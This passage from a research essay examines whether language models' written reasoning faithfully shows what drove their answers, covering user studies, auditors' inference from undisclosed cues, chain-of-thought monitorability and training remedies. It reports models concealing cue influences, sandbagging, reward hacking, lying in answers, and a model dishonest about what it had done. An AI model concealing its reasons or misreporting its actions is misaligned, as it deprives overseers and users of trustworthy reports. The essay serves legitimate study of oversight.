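Palod and colleagues conclude that scratchpads and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, which is somewhat harsher than their figures support. People who saw the scratchpad accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument, which most resembles persuasive justification in a reply, raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than four points. Each group made only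 about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of about seven points could easily be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of showing arguments on both sides.

Another result from the study bears more directly on faithfulness. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, which hadn't solved the problems itself, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had given its answers. In 83.0% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the scratchpads R1 wrote while working out its answers.

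Scratchpads are also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people who read R1's raw scratchpads reported more effort and frustration than people who read summaries or later explanations. Signs of hesitation affect readers differently. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display scratchpads, repeated self-checks made some participants doubt the answer, while most of the others became more confident because they understood the reasoning better. Nearly everyone judged the easy questions correctly, so the study can't show whether doubt helps people catch mistakes.

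Readers notice a missing step less often than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one explanation each of a model's moral judgment about a pictured situation. Some explanations were sound, and in others the researchers had planted a single kind of flaw. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so the 39.4% includes some false alarms. Omissions were the most common flaw in the unaltered model explanations that Park and colleagues examined.

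A confident tone reduced the odds that participants reported an error by about 39%, but barely changed how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the model. Asking users whether they trust a reply would therefore miss the effect. Part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, because the estimate combines sound and flawed explanations.

Experience with a model may not correct misplaced trust unless people learn when the model was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chat model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback,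 the wrong assistant persuaded participants in 48% of cases and the right one in 38%.

The conversations were also substantially more persuasive than the assistant's answer alone, so the words around an answer matter. But Jones and colleagues instructed the model to argue for its assigned side, which ordinary assistants don't do. They also chose questions that people find misleading. Students in a trial run got only 47% right with two options, so people often favoured the wrong answer to begin with. The result is most relevant to advice whose outcome the user won't learn for months, if ever. The teacher who books a coach and a minibus will probably never find out whether the train would have been better.

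### What silence tells an auditor

An auditor has a harder task than the other two because she wants to know about the model as well as the answer. Many researchers treat written reasoning as a way to learn about the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret a model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

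Suppose the auditor is worried about a particular cue, such as a professor's opinion in the prompt, and finds a reply that doesn't mention it. How much this should reassure her depends on the disclosure rate. Take 1,000 answers, 200 of which were decided by the cue, and assume for now that the model never falsely credits the cue.

Suppose a cue decides 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the model discloses the influence in 59% of those 200, the rate Chua and Evans found for DeepSeek-R1 and the professor cue. That gives 118 answers with a disclosure and 82 without one. The other 800 answers also contain no disclosure, because the cue didn't decide them. When an auditor reads an answer with no disclosure, they can therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the cue decided it from 20% to 9.3% (82 of 882).

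Suppose a cue decides 200 of a model's 1,000 answers. At DeepSeek-V3's disclosure rate of 7%, only 14 of those 200 answers mention the cue's influence. The other 186 are among the 986 answers that don't mention it, so the cue decided 18.9% of those. An auditor who finds no mention of the influence therefore learns almost nothing, because the chance that the cue decided the answer falls only from 20% to 18.9%.

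In general, if p is the share of answers that the cue decides and d is the disclosure rate,

> P(cue-driven | silent) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

When the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, an auditor multiplies the odds that the cue decided the answer by 1 − d. How much this changes the probability depends on the auditor's prior probability.

| Share of answers the cue decides | After silence, if d = 59% | After silence, if d = 7% |
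|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 9.3% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 29.1% | 48.2% |

To bring a 20% suspicion down to 1%, she would need a disclosure rate of about 96%.

False admissions make silence slightly weaker evidence that the cue had no effect. When R1 credited the professor, the cue had changed the answer only 63% of the time. If the 118 true admissions are 63% of the total, there are also about 69 false ones, which come from the 800 answers the cue didn't change. That leaves 813 answers with no admission, and the cue decided 82 of them, or 10.1%. The greater loss is that an admission alone no longer proves the cue changed the answer.

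The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the disclosure rate, d. Researchers can measure it for a cue they planted, but she may be looking for an influence that nobody has tested, and the rates vary widely from cue to cue. R1 never disclosed the influence of a user's "Are you sure?", so its silence about that cue would give her no reason to change her estimate. If she assumed a rate of 59% when the true rate was 7%, she would put the risk at 9.3% when it was twice that. Preference training that lowers disclosure can cause this error unnoticed, because a reply that conceals a cue looks the same as one that had no cue to conceal.

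The auditor also can't rely on showing that the reasoning and the answer are connected. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves that reading a chain of thought can help a monitor only if the reasoning carries information about the output, but that this condition isn't sufficient. An explanation written after the answer was chosen also meets it. The auditor can tell from a paragraph about Saturn's density that the answer is Saturn, which she could already see, but she learns nothing about the astronomer.

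Even when reasoning caused the answer, it may still omit something that influenced that answer, as the researchers who pasted reasoning between prompts showed. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also found reasoning that acknowledged the cue but had little effect on the model's confidence in its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* therefore separately requires that the model use its chain of thought and that the chain of thought include whatever mattered in the prompt.

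### When the history doesn't matter

There is a good case for expecting less than this of written reasoning. A correct sorting program works whatever led the model to write it, just as a valid proof holds however the mathematician found it. If a user can check the product, persuasive justification is harmless, and good justification is better than a faithful but rambling account of how the model reached its answer.

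This works only if someone does the checking. The evaluators in the programming experiment could run the programs, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong ones after the model was trained. A program can be checked in principle, but two or three simple tests aren't enough. The auditor may also want to know things that a program's correctness doesn't show, such as whether the model copied code it had no permission to use.

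nostalgebraist's 2024 post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues more broadly that people have drawn too sweeping a lesson from the research. Human explanations also omit most of what influenced a decision, but nobody concludes that asking people for their reasons is pointless. Some tests also count sensible behaviour as unfaithful. For example, a researcher might insert the false claim that Parisians speak Italian into a model's reasoning. If the model still answers "French", the test counts this as a failure to follow the reasoning, even though the model may simply have corrected the error.

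The post's positive argument is that a model has to write out long calculations, and reading them in ordinary language is far easier than interpreting the network's internal activity, even if the text sometimes misleads. However, nostalgebraist expects unfaithful reasoning where training discourages a model from revealing its real reasons. In-reply reasoning under a reward model that penalises admissions is a clear example, so the objection does not remove the main concern about such reasoning.

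METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested a similar idea. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all of ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made a lucky guess very unlikely, an improvement on multiple-choice versions of the test. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of multiple-choice questions twice without clues, it corrected 16 of its 52 mistakes on the second attempt.

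Some of METR's 131 clues stated the answer outright, and others took several steps to work out. Among 21,272 responses where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. METR deliberately used a lenient standard. A model that falsely claimed to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7 would pass, because a reader could still follow the calculation.

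METR then gave OpenAI's model o3 the problem, reasoning and answer from each response, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the response had used one. It caught 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that hadn't. It did almost as well on clues that needed no working, where the reasoning was often unfaithful. In the auditor's example, a detector this accurate would miss one or two of the 200 cue-driven answers and clear about 770 of the others. About 0.2% of the cleared answers would be cue-driven, compared with 9.3% when the auditor relies on the model to disclose the cue.

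So a reader who looks for signs of a cue can do much better than one who waits for an admission, but it is hard to say how much better in practice. The responses with clues came from problems the model couldn't solve, while those without came from problems it sometimes could, so the detector may partly have been picking up on correct answers that lacked a real solution. METR also instructed the models to use the clues, in rather unnatural prompts, and acknowledges that this may have made detection easier.

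METR's tests also looked at reasoning in scratchpads. METR expects replies to look more faithful on average, because preference training rewards informative replies. But it thinks they could be more deceptive at the extremes, because the same training gives models a reason to shape what they say. It didn't test either idea.

### Judgments that rest on unstated weighing

METR says its optimism does not extend to influences simple enough to act without any written steps, which the reasoning may not show at all. Its examples include agreeing with a user to please her and considering a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, when reviewing a résumé.

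Suppose a company asks a chatbot to choose between two applicants, one with eight years' experience and no degree, the other with a degree and three years' experience. The chatbot recommends the first and cites his experience. On another day, it recommends an applicant with a degree over a more experienced one and cites her training. Every statement in both replies is true, and both reasons are respectable. But the choices depended on how much weight the model gave to experience and to training, which neither reply states. An applicant's name could have shifted those weights slightly without any sign of it in the reply.

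Checking the stated reasons will not uncover this, and a detector will find little, because the model had no calculation to write down. The same is true of much medical, legal and financial advice, where several considerations are sound and the hard part is balancing them. The museum trip was a mild case. An auditor who suspected the hiring advice would do better to change only the applicants' names and count how often the recommendation changes.

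## Choices about what to grade and what the reply should say

A developer who wants more informative reasoning than the hiring advice gave has to change what training rewards or what they expect a good reply to contain. Each option helps with part of the problem, and a developer can combine several.

### Grading the reply but not the scratchpad

The simplest policy is to show graders only the reply, not the scratchpad. The model then loses no reward directly for writing down a doubt, or even a plan to cheat, that it has learned to leave out of its replies. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends more generally that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile. Its endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's Samuel Bowman.

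Wu, Lan and colleagues used this arrangement in *Thinking LLMs* (2024), before reasoning models were common. They prompted a small chat model to write out its thoughts before replying. A judge model scored several replies without seeing the thoughts, and the best and worst attempts, thoughts included, became a preference pair. Training therefore also favoured thoughts that came before high-scoring replies, which was a useful form of conditional spillover. At first, replies written after thinking were worse than direct ones, but after several rounds of training they were better.

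DeepSeek-AI applied the policy only in part, excluding R1's scratchpad from the helpfulness reward but not from the harmlessness reward. Anthropic took a similar approach to style when it first showed users a Claude model's thinking, in February 2025. It said it had not applied its usual character training to the thinking, partly to leave the model free to think whatever it needed to. Anthropic later exposed some scratchpads to reward code by mistake, which shows that such a policy needs checks.

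Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought. This wording still allows mild grading of the chain of thought and indirect pressure on it from grading the reply. OpenAI kept the policy after discovering that it had accidentally exposed chains of thought to some of its graders.

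In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk backed by evidence. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could still shape the scratchpad earlier, through the example reasoning that a model learns to imitate.

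The guidelines also recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environments. This makes sense if the grader can see what the model did. If the grader learns of an exploit only when the reply admits it, the penalty teaches the model to stop admitting exploits, and that habit could spill over into the scratchpad.

The evidence that the policy preserves monitorability is encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their scratchpads got shorter during training and monitorability fell, a decline that an average over many tasks might not show.

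Noise in the measurements can also look like a change in the model. Some of OpenAI's tests alter a prompt to provoke a behaviour, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), and then check whether a monitor catches it. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the alteration and 30 times without. Even if the alteration does nothing, chance will make the behaviour look more common in about half of the problems, and the monitor will be marked wrong for not detecting an effect in them.

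This seems to have caused an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run. Guan and colleagues now use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor. Under this rule, too few problems qualify from about step 600 for a reliable score. The fall was therefore probably an artefact, but the test can't show that monitorability held up.

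The policy has drawbacks. An ungraded scratchpad may be hard to read, as R1-Zero's was when it mixed languages, and a developer may not want to show it to users. Relying on scratchpads can also require more computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons less, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

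Outsiders have mostly had to rely on developers' own accounts of what they show their graders, but that may change. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

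Even if a developer follows the policy perfectly, graders still judge any reasoning in the reply. The policy doesn't help a user who sees only the reply, and it has little effect on a chat model that has no scratchpad.

### Grading each step for correctness

Another option is to have graders score whether each step of the working in a reply is right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a reward model on them. Choosing among many solutions to each problem, this reward model picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

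Safety researchers have disagreed about grading the steps of a model's reasoning. Supporters argue that it rewards reasoning people have approved, whereas a model rewarded for outcomes can exploit flaws in how the developer measures them. Others, including many people at OpenAI, preferred outcome rewards because these put no direct pressure on the reasoning text. The right choice seems to depend on where the reasoning is. Grading steps in a scratchpad puts pressure on text that an overseer may need to read for signs of bad intentions. Preference training already grades reasoning in the reply, so scoring those steps for accuracy may just reduce the influence of the graders' taste.

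However, correct steps can still be unfaithful. In Ferreira and colleagues' tablet problem, the model gave a correct explanation only when the prompt contained the forbidden solution, and a step-level grader would give that explanation full marks.

A step can faithfully reflect the model's reasoning and still be wrong. If a reply accurately shows that the model relied on the false rule about Saturn's density, a step-level grader will penalise that step. Ideally, training would then correct the rule, but it could instead teach the model to keep relying on the rule while giving a better argument.

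Step-level grading can also discourage exploration in written reasoning. When a model tries a method, finds that it fails and switches to another, some of its written steps lead nowhere. If graders mark these steps as errors, the model will learn not to write out failed attempts. Graders could avoid this by penalising only mistakes that the conclusion relies on, but they would then have to work out which mistakes those are.

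The method is expensive because people have to label individual steps or check a model's labels. It also works best where steps are clearly right or wrong, which rules out much advice.

### Training for faithfulness itself

To reward faithfulness directly, a developer needs a way to measure it, but some published measures come closer to measuring good reasoning than faithful reasoning. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, GRPO scored clearly higher than DPO on a 14-billion-parameter model. Another language model rated the reasoning 0.748 out of 1 after GRPO and 0.576 after DPO, and a program that checks whether one text implies another gave 0.491 and 0.314.

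GRPO, though, rewarded the format, the final answer and the numbers in the working. The rating covered coherence and correctness, and the program compared the reasoning with a reference explanation. None of this tests whether the reasoning led the model to its answer. The results also come from 200 test questions and include no scores for the models before training, so they can't show that either method made the reasoning more faithful.

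Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, measured faithfulness by intervening on the model or its reasoning. They had three small open models write several chains of thought for each multiple-choice question, scored the chains on one measure, and trained each model to prefer the highest-scoring chain to the lowest. They then checked whether each model had also improved on the other measures.

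Four of the measures changed the text of the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols or rewording it. The first three changes should affect the answer if the model relies on its reasoning, while rewording should not. For another type of measure, the researchers made the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checked whether the answer changed.

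Training on one of the text-based measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Luck alone would produce an improvement in about half the cases, so the gains carried over only weakly. Some measures conflicted. When Sun and colleagues trained models to respond to inserted mistakes, the models' scores on the rewording measure fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its reasoning may also become more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

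Training on the unlearning measure carried over more reliably, improving the text-based measures in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. These gains were all small, averaging 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 when the models only imitated the highest-scoring chains. Accuracy rose by several points on the science questions and barely changed on the logic questions.

Sun and colleagues also combined models trained on different measures by adding together the changes training had made to their weights. On science questions, one combination raised the Llama model's score on the cutting-short measure from 0.121 to 0.376, far more than training on either measure alone did. The same combination did worse than the untrained model on the rewording measure. A developer that reported only the first score would therefore misrepresent the model's faithfulness.

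In one example of what training may have changed, a model was asked for a good way to improve health. It chose a spa trip but wrote that a spa might not do much for general health. After training, it chose the same answer and correctly cited a fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. The new reasoning fits the answer better, but a grader who only wanted a convincing reply would also have liked the change.

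These experiments leave out cue disclosure, because results depend heavily on how researchers identify an admission. A developer could train for disclosure by running each prompt with and without a cue, which is how Ferreira and colleagues determined what information to give their reward model. A reply would gain a point for naming a cue that changed the answer and lose one for naming a cue that didn't. This would at least double the number of responses the model must generate, and it would cover only the cues that developers think to plant. Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that rewards for informative reasoning can help, but don't show that such training reveals every influence.

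Training can also target honesty in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* describes how OpenAI supplemented its usual reinforcement learning with a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, epistemic humility and transparency in reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered topics including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. This is good evidence that honest behaviour can carry over to new situations, but weaker evidence about faithful reasoning, because the results combine all the traits and a reply can sound transparent without being faithful.

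### A separate confession

Disclosure in a reply competes with everything else graders want from it. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI removed this competition in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, they ask it to write a separate confession reporting whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. They reward the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

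The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it for made-up facts, disobeyed instructions, scheming and reward hacking. When the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of the benefit came from asking for a separate confession.

The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession's reward. This is plausible when the model has broken a clear rule, because a grader can compare the confession with the record of what the model did. It is less plausible for the astronomer's opinion about Saturn, because the model may be no better than the grader at telling whether the opinion decided the answer. The same weights also produce both the answer and the confession, so training on one may still affect the other even when their rewards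 are separate.

A confession helps an overseer immediately, but it helps a user only if the developer shows it to her or uses it to correct the reply. Otherwise the reply can remain as confident and one-sided as before.

### Rewarding accurate doubt

Graders and reward models often mark down hedged replies, even when the doubt is justified. A developer can counter this by rewarding accurate doubt. Suppose the model states its confidence q in an answer, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One standard reward is based on the Brier score, a measure developed for weather forecasts:

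> reward = 1 − (q − y)²

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

> 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q). It is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

This reward has a loophole if a developer uses it alone. When q equals p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p). An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 1. Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. The average becomes 1 + p², so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

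A preference for confidence can still distort the result. Suppose a reward model favors replies that sound sure, adding b × q to the reward. The stated confidence that earns the most reward then becomes p + b/2, up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.2, a model that has a 60% chance of being right will state 70%. The developer would have to correct the reward model too, or make the reward for calibration large enough to outweigh the reward model's bias.

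Leng and colleagues, who had found that reward models favour high stated confidence, tried two corrections. In one, they trained a reward model on examples that included confidence scores. In the other, they adjusted rewards according to how a reply compared with a running average of earlier ones. Both methods made stated confidence more accurate, and the models performed about as well as after ordinary preference training.

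Calibration helps a user decide whether to rely on an answer, but it requires answers that someone can check, and it doesn't make the stated reasons faithful. If a model follows the astronomer and such answers are right 60% of the time, it can accurately report 60% confidence without mentioning him, so an auditor still wouldn't know what decided the answer.

### What developers ask replies to say

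With a written norm, graders have a standard besides their own taste. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Its reasoning before an answer can be exploratory, but should lead into the final response and reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour. DeepSeek-R1's reply about catheters fails by that standard because it gives an argument that appears nowhere in the model's scratchpad.

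OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires more of the reply. The versions published in 2025 treat the scratchpad as hidden and say that users may see at most a summary. They also say that the model should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. This is a useful test of what a reply can leave out. The chatbot could omit the single coach it had ruled out, but it would have to say that it didn't know how far the station was from the museum.

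A norm has little effect on training if graders can't detect when a reply breaks it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report saying that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. This was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling the release. A developer can detect that kind of dishonesty by comparing the reply with a log of the model's actions, but it has no equivalent log of the model's reasons.

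### Whether a reply should contain working

There is a reasonable case for leaving working out of replies altogether. It takes time to read and costs money to generate, and a model with a scratchpad doesn't need working in the reply to reach the answer. If graders have shaped the working to be convincing, it may also give users unjustified confidence, a risk that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns about.

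But a bare answer hides doubt as much as a one-sided argument does. Sun also notes that in fact-checking and other high-stakes work, people want to know how a model reached its answer so they can decide whether to rely on it. She therefore treats usefulness as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Written reasoning can be useful even if it is not fully faithful, because a user can check a sum or supply a fact the model lacked. And a chat model without a scratchpad may get the answer wrong if it can't write out its reasoning in the reply.

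Much of the disagreement goes away if a reply can show doubt without showing all the working. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. The reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply the fact can still follow it. A reply can likewise leave out what its reader already knows or can easily work out, but it shouldn't leave out facts that came up only in the model's reasoning and might change the reader's mind.

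The museum reply could have been:

> I recommend the coach and the minibus, for £550. The train would save £37, but I don't know how far the station is, and you were leaning towards the coach.

This is shorter than the original justification and leaves out the seat calculation and the abandoned plan. The teacher can still see what counted against the recommendation, what information the chatbot lacked and what decided the matter. If she knows the station is next door, she can say so.

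A short reply of this kind seems the best default for advice, with full working where the user needs to check it, as in mathematics. Users can also ask for more detail. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the resulting chains of thought improved monitorability. A user who sees only the follow-up reply may benefit less, because preference training has also shaped that reply, which may be a new justification. The honesty of the museum reply also depends on how the model was trained. A model could learn to mention one harmless doubt because graders like how it looks, so developers would still need to test whether the stated doubts and reasons are the ones that matter.

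| Option | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the reply but not the scratchpad | Remarks in the scratchpad that graders might penalise | Reasoning in the reply, and feedback spillover |
| Grade each step for correctness | The accuracy of the stated steps | Omitted influences, and sound arguments that didn't produce the answer |
| Train on a measure of faithfulness | The link between reasoning and answer that the measure tests | Other kinds of faithfulness, including disclosure of cues |
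| Reward disclosure of planted cues | Honest mention of influences that developers can test | Influences that nobody has thought to plant |
| Ask for a separate confession | Admissions that would lower the reply's score | Influences that neither model nor grader can identify, and users who never see the confession |
| Reward calibrated confidence | The user's sense of how likely the answer is to be right | The reasons behind the answer, and advice that nobody can check |
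| Set a written norm for replies | A common standard for graders | Breaches that graders can't detect |
| Keep replies short but state decisive reasons and doubts | The user's chance to correct the model or look further | Whether the stated reasons and doubts are the real ones |
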